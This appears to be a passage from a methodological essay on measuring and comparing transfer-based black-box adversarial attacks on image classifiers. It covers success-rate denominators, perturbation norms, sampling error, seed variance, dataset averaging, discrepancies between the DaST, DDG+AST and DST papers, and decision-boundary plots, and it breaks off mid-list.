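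| All test images | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |
| Those that fooled the substitute | 420 / 600 | 70% |

Dividing by all images gives the attack credit for the target's own mistakes. The less accurate the target, the more credit it gets. If a is the target's accuracy and p the rate over correctly classified images, the rate over all images is 1 − a + ap, provided that the images the target already gets wrong stay wrong. The diffusion paper gives the accuracy of three ResNet-34 targets, from which the effect on real datasets follows:

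| Dataset | Target's accuracy | All-image rate with no attack | All-image rate if half the correct images fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.92% | 6.1% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.89% | 20.1% | 60.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.55% | 35.5% | 67.7% |

An attack that did nothing would score 35.5% on Tiny ImageNet. One that was equally strong on every dataset would score almost 15 points higher there than on CIFAR-10.

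Survey definitions don't always make clear which rate a paper means. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* defines the "fooling rate" as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies, without excluding any images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) also defines the success rate as a misclassification rate, but its definition of a "benign sample", the image that an attack starts from, requires the image to be correctly classified.

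The 70% in the first table instead measures how well adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) computes a strict version of this rate, over only those images that both models classify correctly at first and whose altered versions fool the source model, here the substitute. The argument for these conditions is that a joint rate, which requires all of these events to happen together, can't isolate transfer because it also depends on the accuracy of both models and on how well the attack works on the source.

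That justifies using the conditional rate to study transfer, but not to rank whole attacks. Suppose a second attack fools the substitute with only 60 of the 900 images, and 42 of these fool the target. It also scores 70%, but if no other image fools the target, its rate over correctly classified images is under 5%. The strict version also has the practical drawback of excluding images that the substitute misclassifies. DaST's probability-based substitute was 25.15% accurate on CIFAR-10, so about three quarters of the test images would be dropped before the attack began.

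The diffusion paper uses both kinds of rate. Its reported scores are n/m, but its appendix defines transferability as the chance that an example fools the target given that it fools the substitute. Even n/m is somewhat ambiguous, because m depends on what counts as an adversarial example. In the invented run, m is 900 if the term covers every altered image and 600 if it covers only images that fool the substitute. The first reading fits DaST's description better, but a paper could remove the ambiguity by reporting n and m.

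The targeted rate can include in its denominator images that the target model misclassified before the attack. Suppose there are ten classes and the researchers draw a random wrong class for each image. The target model already assigns the chosen label to only about 11 of the 100 images it misclassifies, so the rule excludes those 11 and keeps the other 89. The targeted denominator is then about 989, compared with 900 for the untargeted attack. Requiring a correct initial classification in both cases would make the two rates easier to compare.

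These exclusions work well for comparing attacks on one target, since every attack starts from the same images. But the remaining images differ between targets with different accuracies, and the less accurate target's set probably has a higher proportion of easy images. Suya and colleagues avoided this in their runtime experiments by using only images that all their targets classified correctly.

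*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) compiles published results for 20 black-box attacks and warns against comparing their success rates directly. Papers differ in what they count as a successful example because they place different constraints on the attack. The most important constraint is usually the limit on how much the image may change.

### What ε allows

A limit ε means little without the norm that measures the change. Write δ = x′ − x for the change to an image with D pixel values, counting each colour channel separately. Three norms are common:

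- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |δ_p|.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δ_p²). DaST's "L_F" distance is the same quantity.
- L0 is the number of pixels that change at all, by however much.

Mahmood and Rathbun cover 20 attacks, 17 of which use the L2 or L∞ norm. The exceptions include CornerSearch, which limits the number of changed pixels, and ColorFool, which uses no norm and recolours parts of the picture within natural-looking ranges.

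Zhang and colleagues allow changes of up to 32/255 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on SVHN and the CIFAR datasets. Their text lists Fashion-MNIST twice, evidently meaning MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. These are L∞ bounds on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so an attack may change each value by up to 32 or 8 of the usual 255 brightness steps. Papernot and colleagues used ε = 0.3 for their main MNIST result, 2.4 times as large as 32/255.

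An L∞ bound of ε also limits the L2 distance to √D · ε, where D is the number of values in the image. This limit is about 3.5 for MNIST at 32/255 and 1.7 for CIFAR at 8/255. For Tiny ImageNet, 8/255 would allow about 3.5. Using the same ε across datasets therefore keeps the maximum change per pixel equal but allows a larger total L2 change in larger images.

Two of the papers don't fully specify their perturbation limits. *Delving into Data* gives "ε = 8" for every dataset, including MNIST, without a unit or a norm. This presumably means 8/255, a quarter of what Zhang and colleagues allow on MNIST. The DST paper doesn't state ε. Its query comparison on the Azure model instead reports an average distance, 3.80 for DST, without naming the norm.

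It's still possible to get a rough idea of DST's ε from this. If no image moves further than √D · ε, the average can't exceed that either, so

ε ≥ average L2 distance / √D.

If 3.80 is an L2 distance on the 0-to-1 scale, DST's attack on the Azure model used an ε of at least 3.80/√784 ≈ 0.136. This minimum is slightly above Zhang and colleagues' MNIST bound and more than four times 8/255. The actual ε could be larger, because many pixels may have changed by less than ε.

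An average distance is a weaker constraint than a bound, because an average of 3.80 could come from images that all moved by 3.80 or from a mixture of tiny changes and very visible ones. It also matters whether researchers average over all the altered images or only the successful ones. Average distances are still useful to report alongside a bound because they can reveal unequal comparisons. In DaST's test of three substitutes on CIFAR-10, untargeted C&W succeeded 56.80% of the time from a VGG-13 and 13.52% from a ResNet-50. The average distances were 1.64 and 0.74, so the VGG-13 examples changed the images more than twice as much. The architecture probably also matters, since ResNet-18 reached only 11.54% at the larger distance.

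Distances can reveal a misprint. For targeted FGSM on MNIST, Zhou and colleagues list their probability-based substitute with a success rate of 20.45% and a distance of 4.49, while the other two entries in that row have a distance of 5.46. A later table gives the same two figures for a smaller substitute network, and lists 23.93% and 5.45 for the large network that the first table should describe. The text also matches 23.93%, since it reports a gain of 11.83 points over the surrogate's 12.10%.

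Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, recommend testing at several values of ε, because robustness scores can change a lot when the limit changes. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark could plot the success rate at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 without training the substitute further. The plot would also help compare attacks that all score near 100% at 8/255, since their scores may well differ at 2/255.

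### Random noise as a floor

Some images would fool the target after a change of size ε in any direction. A benchmark could measure this with random noise. For each correctly classified test image, the researchers randomly add or subtract ε at each pixel value, with equal probability, then clip the result to the valid range and send it to the target. This takes one query per image.

Suppose such noise fools the target on 45 of the 900 images in the invented run. The floor is then 5%, and the attack's 50% clearly depends on having found good directions. If the noise fooled the target on 360 images, the floor would be 40%, and the substitute would have added only 10 percentage points. The results tables of DaST, *Delving into Data* and DST have no row for such noise.

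The noise should take only the values +ε and −ε, as FGSM's changes do. Noise drawn uniformly between them has an L2 norm of only about ε√D/√3, or 58% of the maximum, so it would set the floor too low.

A low noise floor doesn't show that the substitute is a good copy, though. On a linear classifier (which the Azure model probably was), an attack with the right signs shifts the gap between two classes' scores by ε · Σ|v_p|, where v is the difference between their weights. Under random noise, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is ε · √(Σ v_p²). With 784 weights of similar size, the attack's shift is about 28 times as large as the noise's, yet even a crude substitute could find the right signs. A pre-trained surrogate is therefore a useful second reference, because it shows how well an attacker can do without training on the target's answers, while noise shows only the effect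 of a change of size ε.

### Sampling error and paired tests

A test set is a sample of the images an attacker might use, so another sample would give a slightly different score. If n images count towards the rate and a share p of them fool the target, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For an attack success rate of 50% measured on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 3 points to either side. With 10,000 images, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

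The formula requires n, which papers sometimes leave out. Zhang and colleagues don't give it in their main paper, but readers can infer it from the scores. In the two main tables, 59 of the 60 scores for their own attack are multiples of 1/1,024, written as percentages and rounded to two decimals. For instance, their 80.76% on MNIST is 827/1,024. Only about a tenth of all two-decimal percentages match such a multiple, so they almost certainly tested their attack on 1,024 images. The standard error of the 80.76% is then 1.2 points.

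Most of the baselines' scores in the same tables are not multiples of 1/1,024. The baselines may have run on a different number of images, or their scores may be averages of several runs. Either way, the tables may not compare all the attacks on the same images.

When two attacks do use the same images, comparing their separate standard errors wastes information. Suppose attack A fools the target on 520 of 1,000 images and attack B on 490:

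| | B fools the target | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fools the target | 470 | 50 |
| A fails | 20 | 460 |

If each attack had used its own sample of images, the standard error of the 3-point gap would be 2.2 points, and a gap this size could easily be luck. But on 930 of the images the two attacks had the same result, and those images can't favour either one. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, looks only at the other 70. If the attacks were equally good, these should split roughly evenly. The actual split is 50 to 20, so the test statistic is

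(50 − 20)/√(50 + 20) ≈ 3.6,

and chance would produce so uneven a split less than once in a thousand comparisons.

The same totals can come from a much less certain result. If A alone succeeded on 250 images and B alone on 220, the gap would still be 3 points, but the statistic would be only 1.4. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two published percentages. Researchers would have to release a list of which images fooled the target, which for 10,000 images is a very small file.

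In targeted attacks on CIFAR-100, DST beat the next-best method by half a point. Even with all 10,000 test images, the unpaired standard error of that gap would be about 0.6 points. A paired test might still find a real difference, but it would need the results for each image.

### Testing again and training again

A benchmark is supposed to compare two methods of training substitutes, but a paired test compares only one trained substitute from each. The same method produces a different substitute each time it starts from new random weights and generator inputs.

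Suppose that five substitutes trained by one method score 62%, 48%, 55%, 70% and 45%. Their mean is 56% and their standard deviation about 10 points, so the standard error of the mean is about 4.6 points. Researchers who train only the first substitute and test it ten times might get scores between 61.5% and 62.5% and conclude that the method is very stable. In general, with R trained substitutes and K tests of each, the variance of the average is roughly

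σ²_train / R + σ²_test / (R · K),

leaving aside the error from the choice of images. Raising K shrinks only the second term. With one substitute, no amount of testing reduces the first.

FGSM and BIM use no random numbers, so repeating a test with the same substitute and images gives the same score. PGD's random start makes its scores vary slightly.

The papers mostly don't make clear what the researchers repeated. Wang and colleagues write in *Delving into Data* that they conducted "five times over each testing", and in the DST paper the number is ten. Both papers report only averages, and neither mentions retraining the substitute. The wording suggests that they tested one substitute repeatedly. But DST's results include FGSM, for which testing the same substitute ten times would be pointless, so Wang and colleagues may have retrained it. Zhou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues report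 neither repeats nor a spread.

The diffusion paper is clearer, reporting attack success rates averaged over three random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). Its appendix describes three independent trials for the accuracy results. This probably means three trained substitutes, but the paper gives only the averages. Printing all three values would take little space and show whether an average of 70% came from 69, 70 and 71 or from 50, 70 and 90.

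Training substitutes takes a lot of compute, so researchers may have to choose between more seeds and more test images. If the spread between substitutes is around 10 points, going from one substitute to five helps a lot, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 images hardly helps. The swings that Nguyen and colleagues saw within a single training run suggest a spread this large is possible, though they measured accuracy, not attack success.

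### Combining several datasets

With a score for each dataset, it is tempting to average them and name a winner. Here are two invented attacks on three datasets:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 95% | 40% | 30% | 55% | 1.67 |
| Attack B | 70% | 45% | 35% | 50% | 1.33 |

Attack A has a higher mean success rate than attack B because its 25-point lead on the first dataset outweighs its 5-point losses on the other two. If the first dataset is MNIST, the usual first check, A's higher mean comes from the least interesting result in the table.

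Averaging over datasets involves a judgement about how much each one matters, even if nobody states it. Suppose attack A's success rate is 25 points higher than attack B's on dataset 1 and 5 points lower on each of the other two. If dataset 1 has weight w and the other two share the rest, A's lead over B is 25w − 5(1 − w) = 30w − 5 points, so A leads if w is more than one sixth. The plain average sets w to one third with no stated reason.

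Ranks avoid this problem but ignore the size of the gaps between scores. B would have the same mean rank if it had won its two datasets by 0.1 points each, which is well within the sampling error. Mean ranks also depend on which other attacks are in the table. If we add an attack C that scores 80%, 20% and 10%, it beats B on the first dataset and loses to both A and B on the other two. A and B then tie with a mean rank of 1.67, although their scores haven't changed. Winning on two of three datasets is also hardly evidence that an attack is better, because without ties one of any two attacks must win at least two.

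Averaging can also distort a score within a single dataset. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against classifiers of radar images, calculates the rate for each class over correctly classified images and then averages the classes. Suppose the target correctly classifies 90 images of one class and 30 of another, and the attack fools it on 45 and 27 of them, respectively. The class rates are 50% and 90%, which average 70%, but the rate over all 120 images is 72/120, or 60%. Both numbers are legitimate, and a paper needs to state which one it uses.

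The choice of datasets also determines how much each kind of image counts toward the average. The diffusion paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 27.37% across seven benchmarks, apparently in the substitute's accuracy, although the same sentence also gives an attack success rate of 98.68%. Four of the seven benchmarks are small subsets of ImageNet, so ImageNet-style photographs from a handful of classes carry more than half of the weight in that average.

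A real reversal appears in the DST paper's untargeted, probability-based results, which cover nine targets on four datasets. The table averages the scores of two baselines, DaST and MAZE, within each dataset and then in two ways overall:

| | Number of targets | DaST | MAZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 59.98% | 64.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 49.75% | 49.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 30.13% | 27.12% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 26.85% | 25.40% |
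| Mean over the nine targets | | 46.25% | 46.70% |
| Mean over the four datasets | | 41.68% | 41.52% |

MAZE has the higher average success rate if every target counts equally, because three of the nine targets are from MNIST. Weighting every dataset equally instead puts DaST ahead, and it leads on three of the four. Both gaps are under half a point, so neither average is a good reason to prefer one attack. The results for each dataset are more useful. MAZE was about 4 points better on MNIST, DaST was 3 points better on CIFAR-100, and the attacks were close on the other two.

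## One attack, two papers, different scores

Averaging an attack's scores makes sense only if each score is fairly stable. *Delving into Data* (2021) and the DST paper (2022) provide a check on this, because both test DaST and the *Delving into Data* method on the same nine pairs of dataset and target architecture. The papers share three authors, including Wenxuan Wang, the first author of both. The DST paper calls the 2021 method DDG+AST, after its two parts, diverse data generation and adversarial substitute training.

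These are the untargeted success rates with PGD and probability-based access, in percent. The lead is DDG+AST's score minus DaST's, in points.

| Dataset and target | DaST, 2021 | DDG+AST, 2021 | Lead, 2021 | DaST, 2022 | DDG+AST, 2022 | Lead, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AlexNet | 58.86 | 66.31 | 7.45 | 63.34 | 68.29 | 4.95 |
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 54.82 | 62.84 | 8.02 | 60.38 | 65.03 | 4.65 |
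| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 59.62 | 70.27 | 10.65 | 56.21 | 61.47 | 5.26 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 50.28 | 55.76 | 5.48 | 43.64 | 44.87 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 32.45 | 42.31 | 9.86 | 56.25 | 53.91 | −2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 42.77 | 46.82 | 4.05 | 49.36 | 50.30 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 27.39 | 35.48 | 8.09 | 32.94 | 31.88 | −1.06 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 26.18 | 39.29 | 13.11 | 27.32 | 26.56 | −0.76 |
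| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 28.81 | 34.28 | 5.47 | 26.85 | 30.81 | 3.96 |

In 2021, DDG+AST beat DaST on all nine pairs, by 8.0 points on average. In 2022, its average lead was 1.9 points, and DaST was ahead on three pairs. DaST's leads on those three are small enough to be chance, but DDG+AST had led on the same pairs by 8 to 13 points in 2021, and the loss of leads that large is harder to attribute to chance. The change was greater in targeted attacks, where DDG+AST won all nine pairs in 2021 but only four in 2022.

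The two papers' results also differ on which targets are harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, DaST scored 18 points lower against VGG-16 than against AlexNet in the 2021 paper, but 13 points higher in the 2022 paper. DDG+AST also scored lower against VGG-16 than against AlexNet in the 2021 paper and higher in the 2022 paper.

### What changed between the papers

| Setting | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute, MNIST | three convolutional layers | ResNet-34 |
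| Substitute, CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | ResNet-34 |
| Substitute, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
| Substitute, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 |
| Substitute's initial learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| ε | "8", without a unit | not stated |
| Number and size of PGD steps | not stated | not stated |
| Query budget for the nine pairs | not stated | not stated |
| Targets' weights and accuracy | not stated | not stated |
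| Repeats of each test | five | ten |

The learning rates are for each paper's own method, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they also used them for the baselines. Neither paper says whether the 2022 targets were the networks from 2021 or new ones with the same architectures. It's also unclear whether the repeats involved training new substitutes.

In both papers, training uses batches of 500 images and stops at the 150th epoch, but these settings don't establish that the query budgets are equal. An epoch normally means one pass through a training set, and a generator has no fixed training set. Without the number of batches per epoch, 150 epochs could mean almost any number of queries.

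Two attacks in the same table may use different numbers of queries even if they train for the same number of epochs. DDG+AST compares the target's and the substitute's outputs on each synthetic image and again on an adversarial version of it, so it needs two queries per synthetic image, while DaST needs one. Wang and colleagues don't say in either paper what they matched, but if they matched epochs in 2021 and queries in 2022, that alone would have shrunk DDG+AST's lead.

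### What the differences could explain

The most visible change is the substitute, whose architecture can affect scores a great deal. Both papers also test other substitutes, so for three targets we can compare scores from different years using the same substitute architecture. This assumes that DaST used the default substitutes in 2021, which *Delving into Data* implies but doesn't state.

| Target | Substitute | Attack | 2021 | 2022 | Change (points) |
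|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | DDG+AST | 48.94% | 53.91% | +4.97 |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | DDG+AST | 39.29% | 15.93% | −23.36 |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | DaST | 26.18% | 20.48% | −5.70 |
| ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-34 | DDG+AST | 34.28% | 30.81% | −3.47 |
| ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-34 | DaST | 28.81% | 26.85% | −1.96 |

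DDG+AST's score against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 rose by 11.60 points between the two papers. The change of substitute probably accounts for more than half of that increase, because replacing VGG-13 with ResNet-34 raised the score by 6.63 points under the 2021 conditions.

On CIFAR-100, the new substitute explains none of DDG+AST's drop against ResNet-50. Going back to the 2021 substitute under the 2022 conditions lowers the score further, from 26.56% to 15.93%. Something else lowered DDG+AST's score by 23 points and DaST's by only 6. This is the largest unexplained change in the comparison, and it erased DDG+AST's biggest lead.

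A different ε can't explain the pattern by itself, because a larger ε would raise nearly every score and a smaller one would lower nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10, both attacks scored lower against AlexNet and higher against VGG-16 and ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, DaST's scores rose while DDG+AST's fell. A single change in the query budget for each dataset can't explain the CIFAR-10 results by itself either, though a budget that changed differently for each attack could explain the CIFAR-100 results.

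New target weights would explain the CIFAR-10 results better than a new substitute would, because a change in the target would affect both attacks, and the two attacks' scores moved in the same direction on seven of the nine pairs. But a new substitute could also produce this pattern if ResNet-34 suits some targets better than others.

Some evidence counts against the 2022 VGG-16 simply being a weaker network. The DST paper also tests GD-UAP and Cosine-UAP, which look for one noise pattern that fools a model on many images. Both had their lowest CIFAR-10 scores against VGG-16, so it was not an easy target for every attack.

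The settings of the white-box attack could matter too. In 2022, Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison with four white-box attacks, and the winner depended on which one they used. Against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, DaST led with PGD and C&W, but DDG+AST led with FGSM and BIM (by 5 points with BIM). Against AlexNet on MNIST, DDG+AST led by 5 points with PGD and trailed by 5 with BIM. BIM and PGD are almost the same procedure. If swapping one for the other can reverse the ranking, changing the number or size of PGD steps might reverse it too.

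Finally, the scores may differ by chance. In the notes to their published code, Zhou and colleagues warn that DaST performs differently on different machines even with every random seed fixed. They add that training on CIFAR-10 is unstable, for reasons they don't know. In one of the two example logs they describe, training collapsed, while in the other the attack success rate reached 80% after 50 epochs. The rates in these logs are rough estimates, but a method this unstable could easily gain 24 points against VGG-16 with no change of settings.

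The choice of substitute therefore explains part of one large shift in scores and none of another, and ε alone explains neither. The papers don't give enough information to tell whether the rest is due to target weights, query budgets, PGD settings or luck.

### Other scores for the same attack

DaST's score against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 also appears in its original paper and in the paper on Latent Code Augmentation. All of these are for untargeted PGD with probability-based access:

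| Who ran DaST | Substitute | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | VGG-13 | 56.14% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 29.10% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 10.04% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | VGG-13 | 32.45% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet-34 | 56.25% |
| Shao and colleagues | not stated for DaST | 48.65% |

The two VGG-13 rows differ by 24 points, even though they have the same attack, dataset, target architecture and substitute architecture. A difference in ε is unlikely to be the cause. Zhou and colleagues' FGSM perturbations averaged 1.54, which requires an ε of at least 7.1/255, close to the 8/255 that the 2021 paper presumably used.

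Shao and colleagues' scores for DST are within 0.25 points of the DST paper's on four of the five targets that both papers attack, and one of the four, 54.93%, is identical. Substitutes trained separately would not normally produce scores that close. The two sets of scores may come from the same source, so their agreement is weak evidence that DST's results can be reproduced.

*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) reports a far lower score for DaST, 5.68% on MNIST with untargeted PGD. In this test, DaST had only labels and 250,000 queries, an eightieth of what Zhou and colleagues used for their label-based attack on the Azure model. The substitute was 11.62% accurate, barely better than guessing among ten digits, so it had learned almost nothing from the target. The perturbation bound, ε = 0.3, was not strict enough to explain the low score.

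On CIFAR-10, the same paper gives DaST a score of 47.24%, although that substitute was no better, with 11.92% accuracy. The perturbation bound was 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and a perturbation that large probably fools the target on many images whatever its direction. So 5.68% and 47.24% may both come from DaST substitutes that failed to train, and neither should be compared with the scores above.

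### The same Azure scores for two attacks

The DST paper reports the same four untargeted Azure scores, including 95.02% for DST, under PGD in its main results and under BIM in its query comparison. Two different white-box attacks are very unlikely to produce the same four scores, and on MNIST DST scored 82.45% with BIM but 70.48% with PGD. Most likely, Wang and colleagues used a single attack for both sets of Azure scores and one of the two captions names the wrong attack.

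The distances suggest that DST's query comparison used PGD. In Zhou and colleagues' untargeted tests on Azure, the average distance was 3.88 to 3.96 for DaST's PGD examples and 4.72 to 4.79 for its BIM examples. In DST's query comparison, it was 3.79 to 3.90 for the four substitute-based attacks. This is weak evidence because DST's ε is unknown.

The label matters when comparing DST with Zhang and colleagues' attack, which reached 100% with BIM on its own copy of the Azure model. If DST's 95.02% comes from PGD, the difference in white-box attack could explain the whole gap. In Zhou and colleagues' probability-based tests on Azure, switching from PGD to BIM raised DaST's score by 6 points.

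### Changing one setting at a time

An experiment could find the cause of these shifts, starting with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where DaST's score moved most. Researchers would first train DaST and DDG+AST five times each under the 2021 settings, changing only the random seed. If DaST's scores ranged from 30% to 60%, differences between seeds alone could explain both published figures, and the other settings would matter much less.

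If the scores stayed close together, the next step would be to change one setting, retrain, and change it back before trying another:

1. Replace the VGG-13 substitute with ResNet-34.
2. Raise the substitute's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001.
3. Change the query budget, counting every input sent to the target.
4. Retrain the VGG-16 target from new starting weights.

Tests of different ε values and PGD step counts can reuse the trained substitutes, so they need very little compute. DDG+AST also generates adversarial examples during training, and the settings for those should stay fixed.

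The images should also stay fixed, as they do in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026). Its CIFAR tests use all 10,000 test images in a set order, and every attack on a given target starts from the same correctly classified images. A retrained target will classify a slightly different set correctly, so for the fourth change the researchers should use only images that both versions classify correctly.

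Changing one setting at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of settings. A learning rate of 0.001 might improve results with ResNet-34 as the substitute but ruin them with VGG-13. If the rate were raised only with VGG-13, the harm would seem to come from the learning rate alone. Running the test in both directions, from the 2021 settings towards the 2022 settings and the reverse, would reveal many such cases. With four settings, two attacks and five seeds, this takes 100 substitute trainings. Testing all 16 combinations takes 160, so a group that can run 100 should consider the full test.

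Outsiders can run only part of this. They would need to get the target weights from Wang and colleagues, and either ask them for the unstated settings or guess. This problem is smaller for the Azure model, because Zhou and colleagues include a downloaded copy of it with their code.

### Copying a published score or rerunning the attack

Researchers who use an older attack as a baseline can run it themselves or copy its published score. The argument for copying is that the attack's inventors know it best and have the strongest reason to tune it, while a rival's version may contain mistakes or poor settings. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that public software libraries often reimplement attacks without checking them against the original code, which can weaken the attacks or introduce subtle bugs.

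In 2021, Wang and colleagues reported a score of 32.45% for DaST and 42.31% for DDG+AST. Zhou and colleagues had already published a score of 56.14% for DaST on the same architectures, which would have put DDG+AST 14 points behind.

A published score applies only to the targets and settings that produced it. Zhou and colleagues tested DaST on only one of the nine pairs, so the other eight had no score to copy. For that pair they published three scores between 10.04% and 56.14%, depending on the substitute, and whether DDG+AST wins depends on which score is used. A method's inventors may also have tuned it on the same images used to score it, which would make the published score too high.

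Scores for the same attack can differ even between papers that share authors. DDG+AST scored almost 13 points lower against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 in a later paper by three of its inventors, where it was a baseline for their new method, DST. They may have tuned it less carefully as a baseline, but differences in any of the unreported settings could also explain the drop.

Wang and colleagues seem to have used both approaches in 2021. All four of their Azure scores for DaST match the PGD scores in Zhou and colleagues' paper, so Wang and colleagues probably copied them. In untargeted attacks on Azure with probability-based access, DDG+AST's lead over DaST fell from 6.1 points in 2021 to 0.8 in 2022, when the DaST scores were new. DDG+AST's score fell by 3.4 points while DaST's rose by only 1.9, so copying was not the main reason for the change.

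The rerun is the better basis for a ranking because it tests both attacks on the same target. The published score is still a useful check on the rerun and is easy to print in the next column. Readers could then see a 24-point gap between the two, which would need explaining before anyone claimed to have beaten the baseline.

### Rules for reading scores across papers

- Rank attacks only within one table, and keep its conditions attached. DST beat DaST and DDG+AST on all nine pairs with untargeted PGD, probability-based access and ResNet-34 as the base substitute. That claim survives everything above, but it doesn't extend to other substitutes or white-box attacks.
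- Don't move a row from one table to another. With DDG+AST's 2021 scores in place of its 2022 scores, DST would lose on five of the nine pairs.
- Give more weight to an order that appears in separately run tables. With PGD, DDG+AST led DaST by about 4 points or more in both papers on all three MNIST targets and on Tiny ImageNet.
- Compare any gap between papers with how far a single attack moves between papers. DaST's scores changed by 6.6 points on average, up or down, and DDG+AST's by 6.5. A new attack that scores 5 points above an old one in a different paper may be no better.
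- Treat an architecture's name as a description of the target, not as its identity. "VGG-16 on CIFAR-10" may refer to different weights in each paper, with different weaknesses.
- Look up the same result elsewhere in the paper. *Delving into Data* gives DDG+AST's targeted PGD score against AlexNet on MNIST as 59.29% in two tables and 39.29% in a third, and the odd one out is probably a misprint.

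## What pictures of decision boundaries add

A success rate doesn't show why an attack works. Papers on substitute training mostly attribute an attack's success to bringing the substitute's decision boundary close to the target's, and they often illustrate this with a figure. Some of these figures are drawings, and others are maps of data points made with the t-SNE algorithm. Neither shows where a model's boundary runs. To show that, researchers can compute a slice by classifying a grid of images and colouring each grid point by its predicted class.

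### Drawings

*Delving into Data* opens with a drawing in which dashed lines mark the decision boundaries of the target and the substitute. Wang and colleagues draw the lines closer together in the panel for their synthetic images and adversarial examples than in the panel for real training images. Zhang and colleagues also draw two panels. In one, the synthetic images lie far from both boundaries, where they are easy to learn and the substitute learns little from them. In the other, some images lie between the boundaries, where the models disagree.

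Neither group computed these lines from a model. A drawing can still explain an idea. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (Sarwate, 2023) uses one to show how two models can have the same test accuracy but different boundaries. But a drawing isn't evidence that a particular substitute has moved closer to its target. It also leaves out most of the problem, since a ten-class CIFAR classifier can have boundaries between up to 45 pairs of classes, in 3,072 dimensions.

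Zhang and colleagues support their idea with scores. One term in their training loss gives extra weight to images on which the models disagree, and another to images whose adversarial examples transfer. Removing either term lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 4.2 points on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both terms therefore help the attack, but the scores don't show that they help by bringing the boundaries together. The other figures in the main paper, a diagram of the method and curves of loss, accuracy and success rate, don't show the boundaries either.

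### Maps of generated images

t-SNE places points from a space of many dimensions on a flat page. Researchers usually apply it to features, the numbers that a network computes for an image just before it predicts a class. The algorithm first turns the distances between the images' features into similarities p_ij, which are large for close neighbours. It then looks for page positions y_i whose own similarities,

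q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹,

match them as well as possible, by minimising Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij). Close neighbours mostly stay together, but the distance between two far-apart clusters on the page means little.

The t-SNE algorithm calculates positions only for the images it receives, so an empty spot on the map has no corresponding image to classify. The map can show whether a model's features separate two classes, but not where the model switches from one class to the other.

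In the DST paper, Wang and colleagues use the target's features to map 3,000 synthetic CIFAR-10 images from their generator, with and without the component that compares distances between outputs. They judge the images to be more evenly spread with it. The map shows the generator's images but not the substitute. It is also hard to connect to attack success, because the paper measures the component's effect on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the Azure model but not on CIFAR-10. The component raised the success rate by 10.3 points on MNIST and 3.5 points on CIFAR-100.

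*Delving into Data* includes several t-SNE maps. One compares its synthetic images in eight CIFAR-100 classes with DaST's, and its classes look more clearly separated. Another compares real and synthetic images of a single MNIST class, and the synthetic ones cover more of the map. But Wang and colleagues note that there are many more synthetic images than real ones. t-SNE tends to even out densities, so a larger set takes up more room even if its images are no more varied. Plotting equal numbers of real and synthetic images on one shared map would make the comparison fairer.

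The paper also has a figure whose caption promises decision boundaries between two CIFAR-10 classes. It consists of four t-SNE maps with a dashed green line on each:

- (a) real images, on the target;
- (b) real images and their adversarial examples, on the target;
- (c) synthetic images, on the substitute;
- (d) synthetic images and their adversarial examples, on the substitute.

Empty parts of a t-SNE map have no predicted class, so the lines must have been added in some other way, which the paper doesn't explain. Their shapes also can't be meaningfully compared between panels, because each panel has different points and the target and the substitute compute different features, so a position in one panel has no counterpart in another. According to the text, panel (c) shows the substitute with adversarial examples, and its boundary resembles the target's, but according to the caption, the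 adversarial examples are in panel (d).

The figure is meant to support training on adversarial examples, but the attack success rates are again better evidence. On CIFAR-100 with probability-based access, this training raised the untargeted success rate from 31.27% to 35.48%.

### How to compute a slice

Drawing a slice requires an image x and two directions u and v, each a vector with one entry per pixel value. The directions should be at right angles and have L2 norm 1, so that distances in the plot equal L2 distances between images.

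1. Choose a grid of numbers a and b, for example 50 values of each.
2. For each pair, make the image x + au + bv.
3. Classify it with the target T and the substitute S.
4. Draw one panel for each model, with the same colour for the same class.
5. Compute the share of grid points on which the models agree:

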